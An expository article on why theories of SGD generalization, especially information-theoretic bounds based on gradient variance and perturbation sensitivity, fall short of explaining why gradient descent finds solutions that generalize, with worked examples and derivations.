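# Why theories of SGD generalization often do not explain why gradient descent finds solutions that generalize

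## What is puzzling about how SGD generalizes?

Variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) are the standard way to train neural networks. SGD adjusts a network's weights, which are its numerical settings, in many small steps, each using only a few randomly chosen training examples. Networks trained this way usually generalize, meaning they also do well on examples outside the training set, but researchers still disagree about why. Many theorems give conditions under which an SGD-trained network must generalize, but far fewer prove that training produces those conditions.

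### Loss, steps and the generalization gap

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of them and keep 10,000 for testing. A loss function measures how wrong the network is on one labelled example. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, but SGD needs derivatives, so researchers train with a smoother substitute.

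The training loss is the average loss over the n training examples. The population loss is the expected loss on a new example from the distribution that produced the training set. We can't compute it exactly because we don't know the distribution, but we can estimate it with the test loss, which is the average loss over held-out examples. The generalization gap is the population loss minus the training loss. Good performance requires both a low training loss and a small gap. An untrained network has an expected gap of zero, but it classifies only about one in ten CIFAR-10 images correctly.

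SGD lowers the training loss by repeating one update:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \, g(w_t, B_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the vector of all weights at step $t$, and $B_t$ is the batch of examples drawn at random for that step. The gradient $g(w_t, B_t)$ is the direction in which the average loss on the batch rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights in the direction that lowers it fastest. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the length of the step, and the batch size is the number of examples in $B_t$. When every batch is the whole training set, the method is full-batch gradient descent. The sequence of weight vectors over training is the training path.

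A network is overparameterized when it has more weights than there are training examples. Such networks can typically reach interpolation, meaning that they fit every training example and the training loss is at or near zero. The generalization gap is then equal or nearly equal to the population loss, so explaining one amounts to explaining the other.

### Why classical theory expects overfitting

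If a network is fixed before the data is drawn, its training loss is close to its expected loss on new data, because the training loss is an average over n independent examples. This argument fails for a trained network, because its weights depend on those same examples. A training method with enough freedom can pick weights that fit only the quirks of the sample, which is overfitting.

The classical remedy is to ask for more: the training loss must be close to the population loss for every network that the method could return, all at once. This is uniform convergence. If there are N candidate networks and the loss is the error rate, a standard calculation shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every one of them has a gap no larger than

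$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound on the gap grows with the logarithm of N. A network with 1,649,402 weights of 32 bits each can take at most $2^{32 \times 1{,}649{,}402}$ settings. With 50,000 training images, the formula then gives a gap of at most about 19. An error rate can never exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it adds nothing to what we already know.

Learning theorists have better measures of capacity than a raw count. The best known, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that, by the field's central theorem, a class of models has uniform convergence exactly when this capacity is finite, and that the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller. This is the reason for the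 traditional advice to keep models small or penalize complicated ones. A large model may still succeed, but this theorem does not guarantee that it will.

Classical theory could still explain generalization if SGD had a low "effective capacity", meaning that it reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what the architecture can express. This may be the case because SGD runs for a limited time from a particular kind of starting point.

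### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that reply in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They made a copy of the CIFAR-10 training set and gave each image a label drawn at random from the ten classes, so a dog might be labeled "airplane" throughout training. Then they trained the same architectures on the original and the copy, with the same optimizer and settings. Nothing a network could learn from the randomly labeled copy would help it classify a new image.

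The networks fitted both. The table gives their accuracies in percent when trained without data augmentation or weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The networks in the last two rows are fully connected.

| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
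|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor and required no change to the learning-rate schedule. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, training accuracy stayed perfect, while test error rose steadily with that fraction towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy. The same network without regularizers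 reached 59.80% test accuracy when trained on the true labels.

So the effective capacity of SGD on these networks is large enough to memorize the whole training set. Explicit regularizers improve test accuracy, but the classical account cannot explain generalization by them either. On CIFAR-10, random cropping and weight decay together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (which blanks out random units during training) together raised it from 59.80% to 77.84%. But even without them, ImageNet accuracy was far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, and with dropout and weight decay the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

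The table also shows that "good generalization" does not describe all of these networks equally well. The three-layer network and Inception have about the same number of weights, but on true labels the gap between training and test accuracy is nearly 48 points for the three-layer network and 14 for Inception. Architecture therefore has a large effect on generalization that the parameter count does not capture.

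### The data must enter the explanation

Some bounds on the generalization gap depend only on the architecture, the optimizer and the number of examples, and hold for every data distribution. Such a bound has the same value in both runs of the experiment. The small Inception network has a measured gap of 90 points on random labels, so the bound must be at least about that large, and it therefore cannot explain why the gap is only 14 points on the true labels. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a republication with a survey of later work, turned this into a test for any proposed measure. A measure that is the same on natural and randomized data cannot be what determines how well a network generalizes. The paper added that whatever makes these networks easy to train must differ from whatever makes them generalize, since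 training stays easy on random labels.

In a recent version of the experiment, *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) trained 20 convolutional networks on true labels and 20 on one fixed set of random labels, with the same SGD settings and different random starting weights. The networks trained on true labels largely agreed with one another on test images. Those trained on random labels agreed on the training images but diverged on the test images, with growing confidence. SGD therefore does not lead networks to the same function regardless of the data. When the labels contain no pattern, the starting weights determine a network's predictions outside the training set.

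*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) gives an example, small enough to check by hand, of how data and algorithm can combine to produce a good solution. A linear model with six weights, all starting at zero, is trained to fit four examples with labels +1 or −1 and tested on a fifth. Each of the five examples has its own feature, which equals that example's label and is zero in all the others. The sixth feature equals the label in every example of the "real" data set and is zero in every example of the "random" data set.

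On the real data, all four training examples push the sixth weight the same way, so full-batch gradient descent moves it four times as fast as the private weights. Training ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each of the four private ones. These weights fit the training set exactly and predict 0.8 of the correct value on the fifth example, a squared loss (with the usual factor of one half) of 0.02. On the random data, only the private weights can move. They rise to 1, and the prediction for the fifth example is 0, a loss of 0.5. This second solution would also fit the real training data exactly. Gradient descent did not reach it there because it averages gradients across examples, which helped only because the examples had something in common.

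It is less certain how much SGD in particular contributes to generalization. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, studied a procedure with no optimizer, which draws the weights of a large network uniformly at random from all bounded settings that interpolate the data. This is infeasible in practice, but they proved that it generalizes if a much smaller network approximates the true labelling. The small network can fit inside the large one in so many ways that good interpolating settings far outnumber bad ones. Up to logarithmic factors, the error is of order wdWD/n, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network and W and D are those of the large one. Even without an optimizer, the theorem requires labels that a small network can approximate, and random labels would not meet that condition.

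### Four quantities that theories of SGD use

Theories designed to pass the random-label test replace capacity with quantities that depend on the data and the training path. Four such quantities appear often.

Gradient variance measures how much the gradients of different examples or batches differ. It is low if a batch of cats and a batch of trucks would move the weights in roughly the same direction, and high if they would move them in opposite directions. The population-centred gradient variance is the mean squared distance between a batch gradient and the gradient of the population loss. The empirical gradient variance is the mean squared distance between single-example gradients and their average over the training set. At a solution with exactly zero training loss, every training gradient is zero, so the empirical variance is zero too, but the population-centred variance may still be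 large because the gradient of the population loss may be large.

Perturbation sensitivity is how much the loss, or its gradient, changes when random noise is added to the weights. Noise that barely affects the loss at one solution can change it a lot at another.

Sharpness is the curvature of the loss at a solution, and flatness is low sharpness. Two minima can have the same loss but different sharpness, like a ravine and a broad basin whose floors lie at the same height. A small step sideways raises the loss steeply in the ravine but almost not at all in the basin. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, which theorists usually summarize by its largest eigenvalue or by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Sharpness is closely related to perturbation sensitivity, since at a minimum, small Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every weight raises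 the expected loss by about σ²/2 times the trace.

The intuition that flatter solutions generalize better can mislead. As Zhang and colleagues point out, in a linear model the curvature is the same at every interpolating solution. For example, the two solutions for the "real" data above are equally sharp, but their test losses are 0.02 and 0.5.

Mutual information measures how much information the trained weights contain about the training set. It is zero for a program that returns the same weights whatever the data. If a network reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes, all of those labels can be recovered from its weights, which amounts to about 166,000 bits. Formally, mutual information is the relative entropy (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the joint distribution of weights and training set and the distribution they would have if they were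 independent.

### Bounding claims and dynamical claims

Suppose someone proves that the generalization gap is small whenever the gradient variance along the training path is small. A bounding claim like this connects a quantity to the gap but does not establish whether that quantity is in fact small. Similarly, the fact that people with low blood pressure have few strokes does not by itself explain why the patients of a certain clinic have few strokes. To explain that, one must also know that their blood pressure is low and why it is low.

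The missing dynamical claim is that training on the data in question makes the quantity small. Measuring the quantity can partly substitute for this claim. If a researcher trains a network and finds that the quantity is small, the bounding claim implies that this network generalizes. But this doesn't explain why SGD found such a network when others would have fit the data equally well.

In the random-label experiment, the gap is 90 points, so the quantity in any true and non-vacuous bounding claim must be large there. SGD therefore cannot make that quantity small on every data set, and the dynamical claim must depend on some property that photographs with true labels have and photographs with random labels lack.

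Showing which solutions SGD finds and showing that those solutions generalize are separate tasks. Zhang and colleagues show that if SGD on a linear model starts from zero and fits the training data exactly, it finds the solution with the smallest norm (the shortest weight vector) among all those that fit exactly. But the norm was a poor guide to test error. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the norm from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the same weakness in many newer accounts, which identify a preference for "simple" solutions and then assume, without a theorem, that simple solutions generalize.

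Theorems about SGD's generalization often bound the generalization gap without explaining why the bound would be small. For example, in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021) bound the gap using gradient variance and sensitivity to perturbations, but acknowledge that their results do not explain why SGD would make these quantities small.

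## How does a bound based on gradient variance and perturbation sensitivity work?

Neu and colleagues start from an inequality that holds for any learning method: the less information the trained weights contain about the training set, the smaller the bound on the generalization gap. But weights trained by SGD can contain an infinite amount of this information. The proof therefore adds noise to the weights, only in the analysis, then bounds the gap for the noisy weights and adds a penalty for removing the noise.

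### From mutual information to the gap

Let S be the training set of n independent examples, W the final weights, and L(w, S) the average loss of weights w on S. The gap in this section is an expected value, averaged over possible training sets and over the random choices made in training. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, building on work by Russo and Zou, proved that

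$$|\text{gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2R^2\, I(W;S)}{n}}$$

Here I(W;S) is the mutual information between the weights and the training set, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). R describes how widely the loss of a fixed network varies from example to example. Formally, the loss must be R-subgaussian, which means its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Any loss confined to an interval is R-subgaussian, with R equal to half the interval's length.

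The proof is short. Pair the weights W with a fresh data set S′ that played no part in training. The population loss of W minus its average loss on S′ then has mean zero, and it is subgaussian with the smaller parameter R/√n because it averages n independent examples. Pair W with its own training set instead, and the mean of the same difference is the gap. Mutual information is the relative entropy between these two situations, and a standard inequality (due to Donsker and Varadhan) limits how far a mean can shift at a given relative entropy. For every λ > 0,

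$$\lambda \cdot \text{gap} \le I(W;S) + \frac{\lambda^2R^2}{2n}$$

Dividing by λ and choosing the value that minimizes the bound, λ = √(2n·I(W;S))/R, gives the result. The same argument with the sign reversed bounds a negative gap.

In the random-label experiment, the 166,000 bits that a network holds after memorizing all the labels are about 115,000 nats. For the error rate, R is 1/2, so the bound is at least 1.07, which is consistent with the measured gap of 0.90. For the bound to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with the same number of images, the weights could hold no more than 1,000 nats, or about 0.03 bits per image.

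### Why the information can be infinite

A method with a single weight might set it to the average of n real-valued measurements. Two different data sets almost never have exactly the same average, so the weight's exact value carries infinite information about the data, even though averages generalize very well.

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, trace the problem to the infinite information content of even one data point when the data distribution is continuous. For example, the most natural algorithms for learning a threshold, a cutoff on a line that separates two classes, have infinite mutual information on any continuous distribution. Yet classical theory easily proves that these algorithms generalize, because thresholds have a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of 1.

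Plain SGD has the same problem. Once we fix the starting weights and the order of the batches, the training set completely determines the final weights, and such bounds are infinite or trivial for deterministic algorithms, as Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*. Computers store weights with finite precision, which makes the bound finite, but it can still be too large to be useful. If every bit of the small Inception network's 32-bit weights carried information about the data, the bound would allow a gap of about 19, the same figure we got from counting every possible network.

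### Adding noise only in the proof

Adding noise to the weights makes their mutual information with the training data finite, because the noise blurs the weights' later digits. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a variant of SGD, adds Gaussian noise to the weights at every step, and Pensia, Jog and Loh bounded this information for SGLD in 2018. But SGLD is a different algorithm from SGD, and its noise makes it fit the training data worse.

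Neu and colleagues leave SGD alone and define a second, imaginary path beside the real one. Both start from the same weights. The real path follows the usual update, and the imaginary path follows

$$\widetilde W_{t+1} = \widetilde W_t + \varepsilon_t - \eta_t\, g(W_t,B_t)$$

where the virtual noise ε_t is Gaussian with variance σ_t² in every weight. The gradient in this formula is taken at the real weights W_t, whereas SGLD would take it at the noisy ones. Both paths therefore make exactly the same gradient steps, and they differ only by the noise added so far:

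$$\widetilde W_t = W_t + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t = \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_{t-1}$$

The accumulated noise ξ_t is Gaussian with variance σ²₁:ₜ, the sum of the variances of the noise added before step t. If the gradients were computed at the noisy weights, early noise would change later gradients, and the noisy and noiseless paths could end far apart.

After T steps, the real weights are W and the noisy weights are W̃ = W + ξ, with total noise variance σ²_tot = σ₁² + … + σ_T². Write Δ(w, s) for the average rise in the loss on a data set s when this noise is added to weights w. Then

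$$\text{gap}(W) = \text{gap}(\widetilde W) + \mathbb E\left[\Delta(W,S)\right] - \mathbb E\left[\Delta(W,S')\right]$$

The mutual-information inequality applies to the noisy weights, and the last two terms convert it into a bound for the real ones. Only the difference between these terms matters, so if the noise raises the training loss by 0.30 and the population loss by 0.25, they add 0.05 to the bound. They add nothing for a very sharp solution if the noise raises both losses equally.

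### Splitting the information over steps

It remains to bound the mutual information between W̃ and S. The whole noisy path contains W̃, so it carries at least as much information about S as W̃ does. By the chain rule, the information in the path is the sum of what each new point adds to the points before it:

$$I(\widetilde W;S) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} I\left(\widetilde W_{t+1};S \mid \widetilde W_1,\dots,\widetilde W_t\right)$$

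This inequality can be very loose, since the path may contain much information that the endpoint does not. Neu and colleagues suspect that this is why their bound shows no benefit from averaging the weights along the path, a technique known to stabilize learning in many settings. They do not expect a simple fix.

Each term in the sum compares two predictions of the next noisy point, one made with knowledge of the training set and one made without it. Two Gaussians with the same variance σ² in every weight and with means a and b have relative entropy ‖a − b‖²/(2σ²). If a and b are random, the average of this expression is still an upper bound. The information added at step t is therefore at most

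$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2} \times \text{the mean squared difference between two gradients}$$

One of these is the batch gradient that SGD used. The other comes from a "ghost" run of SGD that Neu and colleagues imagine on an independent data set, with its own batches and noise, that happens to have followed the same noisy path so far. The ghost run's gradient differs from the first because its batch contains different examples and because its real weights are different, since it reached the same noisy point with different noise.

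The proof separates these reasons by inserting the gradient of the population loss, written ḡ, at the real weights, the shared noisy point and the ghost run's weights. The squared difference is then at most a constant times the sum of four squared distances. Two of these distances come from the real run. The distance from the batch gradient to ḡ(W_t) measures gradient variance, and the distance from ḡ(W_t) to ḡ at the noisy point measures how sensitive the gradient is to noise. The other two are the corresponding distances for the ghost run, which have the same averages because the two runs have the same distribution.

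The proof steps printed in the paper give a bound on the gap with 8R² under the square root, but the theorem has 4R². Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, quote the theorem with 8R². A later proof by Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, shows that 4R² is valid. It replaces the ghost run with one fixed prediction, a step along the population gradient from the noisy point. This leaves two squared distances instead of four and gives 2R² for a fixed noise schedule.

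### The theorem and its three quantities

Putting the pieces together gives the main theorem of Neu and colleagues:

$$|\text{gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{4R^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{\eta_t}{\sigma_t}\right)^{2}\mathbb E\left[V_t+\Gamma_t\right]} \; + \; \Big|\mathbb E\left[\Delta(W,S')-\Delta(W,S)\right]\Big|$$

V_t is the population-centred gradient variance. During the first pass through the data, each batch is independent of the current weights, so V_t is the variance of a single-example gradient divided by the batch size. On later passes, the weights depend on the examples in the batch, so V_t also includes the squared distance between the average batch gradient and the population gradient. V_t can therefore stay large even at zero training loss.

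Γ_t is the gradient sensitivity, the mean squared change in ḡ when the accumulated noise ξ_t is added to W_t. The third quantity is the penalty outside the square root, which depends on the sensitivity of the loss only at the final weights, whereas V_t and Γ_t affect the bound throughout training.

Suppose that SGD makes a single pass and that the loss is μ-smooth, meaning that moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most μ times that distance. With d weights, Γ_t is then at most μ²dσ²₁:ₜ, and the noise changes the loss by at most μdσ²_tot/2. The bound shrinks like n^(−1/3) with small batches and a learning rate of order 1/n, and like n^(−1/2) with about √n steps, batches of about √n examples and a learning rate of order 1/√n. So the theorem proves generalization under some conditions, but the bound's constants grow with the number of weights, and SGD may fit the training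 data poorly at such small learning rates. With small batches and the classic learning rate of order 1/√n, the bound does not shrink at all, although other methods give a rate of n^(−1/2) for convex losses in that case.

### Choosing the noise level

With more virtual noise, W̃ carries less information about the training set, which lowers the variance part of the square root. The noise also moves W̃ further from W, which usually raises the penalty. It may not lower the sensitivity part of the square root, because under the smoothness assumption, doubling every σ_t² can double the gradient sensitivity Γ_t, which cancels the gain from dividing by σ_t².

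The theorem holds for every noise schedule fixed in advance. It bounds the gap of plain SGD, which doesn't depend on the σ_t, so each schedule gives a valid upper bound on the same number and we can use the lowest. This is an advantage over SGLD, where each noise level defines a different algorithm and the user must choose one before training. But the bound for SGLD has neither Γ_t nor the penalty, because the harm done by the noise is already included in SGLD's training loss.

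"Fixed" means that the σ_t can depend on the data distribution but not on the particular training set or the path of a single run. The terms in the theorem are expected values, so the best schedule is a fixed list of numbers, even if nobody knows it before training.

A more general version of the theorem lets the noise differ by direction, with any fixed covariance matrix Σ_t at each step. The noise can then be large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it is sharp. Changes in the gradient contribute less to the bound in directions with more noise.

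### Removing the gradient sensitivity

Γ_t appears because the comparison gradient depends on where the noisy path is. Wang and Mao remove it by comparing the batch gradient with a constant vector, the average gradient over both the data and the possible weights at that step. Their gradient variance, written 𝕍_t here, is centred on this vector. It is generally larger than V_t, but the difference becomes very small near a minimum, where gradients are tiny. Their theorem is

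$$|\text{gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{R^2d}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\left(1+\frac{\eta_t^2\,\mathbb E[\mathbb V_t]}{d\,\sigma_t^2}\right)} \; + \; \Big|\mathbb E\left[\Delta(W,S)-\Delta(W,S')\right]\Big|$$

The logarithm appears because a normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, which limits how much information a signal of a given strength can convey through Gaussian noise. Since log(1 + x) ≤ x, the square root is at most the square root of (R²/n) Σ η_t²𝔼[𝕍_t]/σ_t², which has the form of the earlier theorem without Γ_t.

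Without Γ_t, the best noise level can be worked out by hand, given two further assumptions. One is that the noise does not lower the population loss on average, which allows us to drop Δ(W, S′) and bound the gap from above. The other is that the loss near W is well approximated by a quadratic. The rise in training loss is then half the total noise variance times the trace of the Hessian. Write h for the expected trace and use the same σ at every step. The bound becomes

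$$\frac{A}{\sigma}+B\sigma^2, \qquad A=\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t^2\,\mathbb E[\mathbb V_t]}, \qquad B=\frac{T h}{2}$$

Its derivative, −A/σ² + 2Bσ, is zero when σ³ = A/(2B). At that point A/σ equals 2Bσ², so the information term is twice the penalty and the total is 3Bσ². Substituting for σ gives 3(A/2)^(2/3)B^(1/3), or

$$\text{gap} \le \frac32\left(\frac{R^2\,T\,h}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t^2\,\mathbb E[\mathbb V_t]\right)^{1/3}$$

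This closed form contains no noise level. It multiplies the gradient variance along the path by the sharpness at its end, so a small value of one can offset a large value of the other.

Adding equal noise at every step makes the bound looser than necessary when the gradients shrink during training. The best fixed schedule makes σ_t² proportional to η_t√𝔼[𝕍_t], which replaces T Σ η_t²𝔼[𝕍_t] with (Σ η_t√𝔼[𝕍_t])². The new expression is never larger, and late steps that barely move the weights add little to it. Wang and Mao also allow zero as the comparison vector, in which case 𝕍_t is the squared length of the batch gradient. The sum Σ η_t√𝔼[𝕍_t] is then roughly the length of the training path, and the bound is small if SGD travels a short distance to a flat solution.

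For linear regression, the terms of the bound can be written explicitly. Suppose that every input vector has length 1 and the loss is half the squared error. The trace of the Hessian is then 1, and the squared length of a single-example gradient is twice the loss on that example. Wang and Mao's bound becomes 3(R²T Σ η_t²ℓ_t/(4n))^(1/3), where ℓ_t is the expected loss at step t. The sum is smaller when the loss falls quickly during training. They derive a similar bound for a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units in which only the first layer is trained, and that bound also depends on the share of units that are active.

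### A worked example

These numbers are invented to show the scale. A network trains on n = 50,000 examples with losses between 0 and 2, so R = 1. It takes 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient variance is 1 throughout, and the Hessian trace is 100 at the end of training.

The sum of η_t²𝔼[𝕍_t] is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 100. Multiplying this by R²T/n = 0.2 and by the trace gives 2,000, the quantity under the cube root. The cube root of 2,000 is about 12.6, so the bound is 1.5 × 12.6, or about 18.9. Its closeness to the figure of 19 above is a coincidence. With these losses, the generalization gap can't exceed 2, so the bound is vacuous. It would fall below 2 only if the product under the cube root were about 840 times smaller.

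| Change to the example | Product under the cube root | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 18.9 |
| Gradient variance 0.01 instead of 1 | 20 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 steps instead of 10,000 | 20 | 4.1 |
| 50 million examples instead of 50,000 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Gradient variance 0.01 and Hessian trace 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The bound scales with the cube root of the gradient variance, so reducing the variance by a factor of 100 lowers the bound by a factor of only 4.6. The number of steps affects the bound in two ways, because each step adds both a gradient and more noise.

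The best noise level in the original example is σ = 0.0036 per step, which adds up to a standard deviation of 0.36 in every weight by the end of training. At that level, the information term allows about 4 million nats, or 115 bits per training example, though 3.3 bits are enough to store one of ten class labels. The penalty is 6.3, but a loss that stays between 0 and 2 cannot rise that much, so the quadratic approximation has already failed. Using the version with the logarithm wouldn't help, because log(1 + x) is almost equal to x when x is small, and with 1.6 million weights x is only about 0.0005.

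### Noise that depends on the training path

A noise schedule fixed in advance has to suit every possible run. Suppose half of all runs end at a solution that is sharp along one weight and flat along another, and the other half end at a solution with these directions swapped. The fixed noise must then be small in both directions, while noise chosen for each run could be large in that run's flat direction.

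*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows the perturbation of the path to depend on everything in the run, including the training set. It adds further independent Gaussian noise to limit the mutual information. The resulting bound was only slightly larger than the measured generalization gap for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

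In May 2026, Partohaghighi took a more restricted approach that stays closer to the original proof. The noise covariance Σ_t can depend on past weights, batches and gradients, but not on the current batch or anything later. Σ_t is a fixed matrix given the past, so the Gaussian comparison at each step still works.

The chain rule is harder to satisfy, because it requires a prediction made without the training set. Past gradients depend on the training set, so the size and shape of the noise may themselves reveal something about it. The prediction must therefore use a reference covariance Σ_t^ref that depends only on the noisy path so far and on randomness unrelated to the training set. If the reference differs from the actual covariance, each step has an extra cost, equal to the expected relative entropy between Gaussians with the two covariances:

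$$C_t=\frac12\,\mathbb E\left[\operatorname{tr}M_t-d-\log\det M_t\right], \qquad M_t=(\Sigma_t^{\text{ref}})^{-1}\Sigma_t$$

The bound is then

$$|\text{gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2R^2}{n}\sum_t\left(2\eta_t^2\,\mathbb E[V_t+\Gamma_t]+C_t\right)} \; + \; \text{penalty}$$

with V_t and Γ_t now measured relative to the reference covariance, which takes the place of the division by σ_t², and the penalty computed with the adaptive noise.

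The extra term in the bound is zero if the noise schedule is fixed, if it depends only on randomness unrelated to the data, or if the actual covariance can be recalculated from the noisy path. In other cases, one can obtain a reference covariance by applying the same rule for choosing the noise to a separate run of SGD on an independent data set. The extra term is then small only if the rule produces nearly the same covariance on both data sets.

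When a network has many weights, the reference variance must be very close to the actual variance. If the actual variance is c times the reference variance in all d weights, the penalty is d(c − 1 − ln c)/2 nats per step. For a network with 1,649,402 weights, a 10% mismatch (c = 1.1) adds about 3,900 nats per step. Over 10,000 steps, the total is about 39 million nats, roughly ten times the information term in the worked example. A 1% mismatch adds about 410,000 nats over the same number of steps.

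## Why does such a bound not explain good generalization?

In their closing discussion, Neu and colleagues call their results "far from being truly satisfactory". They do not know whether gradient variance and perturbation sensitivity are the right quantities to describe how SGD generalizes. They expect that testing the theory by experiment would be extremely hard, and they think it unlikely that anyone could prove matching lower bounds. They also admit that nothing in the paper explains why SGD would make these quantities small.

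A full explanation would be an argument like this:

1. If the gradient variance, the gradient sensitivity and the penalty are small, the generalization gap is small.
2. SGD makes them small on the data in question.
3. SGD also reaches a low training loss.
4. Therefore the population loss is low.

Neu and colleagues prove the first statement, the bounding claim. We can observe the third in any successful training run. The second, the claim about the dynamics, is missing, and the details of the theorem make it harder to establish than it may seem.

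### The theorem takes the path as given

The bound depends on the weights that SGD visits, so finding out whether the quantities in it are small requires training networks and measuring them.

The proof assumes very little about the path SGD takes. The learning rate enters the bound only as a square, η_t². If we reverse the sign of every update, so that SGD ascends the loss, every step of the proof still works and the formula is the same. The bound therefore cannot by itself explain any generalization benefit that comes from descending the loss.

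Neu and colleagues also prove a version for any learning algorithm at all:

$$|\text{gap}| \le \inf_{\Sigma}\left\{\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{n}\,\mathbb E\left[\|W-W'\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}\right]} + \Big|\mathbb E\left[\Delta_\Sigma(W,S')-\Delta_\Sigma(W,S)\right]\Big|\right\}$$

Here W′ denotes the weights that the same algorithm produces on an independent data set, and Σ is the covariance of the virtual noise, which also sets the scale for measuring distance. The bound is small if two training sets from the same distribution lead to similar weights, and if adding noise about as large as the difference between those weights changes the training and population losses by similar amounts. Whether both conditions hold depends on the algorithm and the data.

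Measuring the quantities is not enough for a complete explanation, because a property found in one set of runs need not appear again on a different data set or with a different learning rate. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes a programme that relies on such measurements: run SGD on deep networks, find a desirable property that the trained weights have in practice, and prove that this property implies good generalization. This explains the network's generalization by a property that SGD happens to produce.

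Dziugaite and Roy, who derived the SGD bound with two coauthors, had already faced the same problem in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). They started from weights found by SGD and searched nearby for a probability distribution over weights that gave a good PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error of a network with weights drawn from that distribution. The resulting bound was non-vacuous, but they left open whether SGD necessarily produces the structure that made the bound non-vacuous. They suspected that one condition might be a Bayes error rate close to zero, where the best possible classifier makes almost no mistakes. This is at least the right kind of condition, since true labels on clear photographs nearly meet it, while random labels in ten classes have a Bayes error rate of 90%.

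### At interpolation, the variance depends on unseen data

When a non-negative loss is exactly zero on every training example, every batch gradient is zero too, so V_t reduces to the squared length of the population gradient ḡ:

$$V_t(w)=\mathbb E\left[\|0-\bar g(w)\|^2\right]=\|\bar g(w)\|^2$$

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the training loss approaches zero without reaching it, and the identity holds approximately.

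So V_t is small at an interpolating solution only if the average gradient on new data is small. One reason it might be small is that the network already does well on new data. If the loss is μ-smooth, a gradient step of length ‖ḡ(w)‖/μ lowers the population loss by at least ‖ḡ(w)‖²/(2μ). Since the loss can't fall below zero, it follows that

$$V_t(w)\le 2\mu\times\text{population loss}$$

Good generalization makes the variance small, so explaining good generalization by the small variance would be circular, unless the variance is small for some independent reason.

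Chatterjee and Zielinski's linear model, with four training examples and one test example, illustrates this. We treat the test example as representing all new data. With squared loss, the gradient on an example is the prediction error times the input vector. On the "real" data, the test error is 0.2 and the input has squared length 2, so V_t is 0.04 × 2 = 0.08, and the test loss is 0.02. On the "random" data, the test error is 1 and the input has squared length 1, so V_t is 1, and the test loss is 0.5. To calculate V_t, we needed the error on the test example, which already gives us the test loss.

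The reverse implication fails because gradients on different examples can cancel. For example, if two new examples have the same input and opposite labels, and the model predicts 0 for both, the average gradient is zero but the loss is not. So although a small V_t at interpolation is a fact about unseen data, it does not guarantee that the model performs well on that data.

Unseen data also matters before interpolation. If each batch is a fresh random draw from the training set, the expected variance splits into two parts:

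$$\mathbb E[V_t]=\mathbb E\|g(W_t,B_t)-\nabla L(W_t,S)\|^2+\mathbb E\|\nabla L(W_t,S)-\bar g(W_t)\|^2$$

The first part is the noise from using batches, which we can measure on the training set. The second is the squared slope of the generalization gap, since the gap is the population loss minus the training loss. Full-batch gradient descent has no batch noise, so only the second part remains. An expansion by Partohaghighi implies that, for small noise of equal size in every direction, the penalty is about half the total noise variance times the difference between the Hessian traces of the population loss and the training loss. The theorem thus bounds the gap partly by the gap's slope along the path and its curvature at the end.

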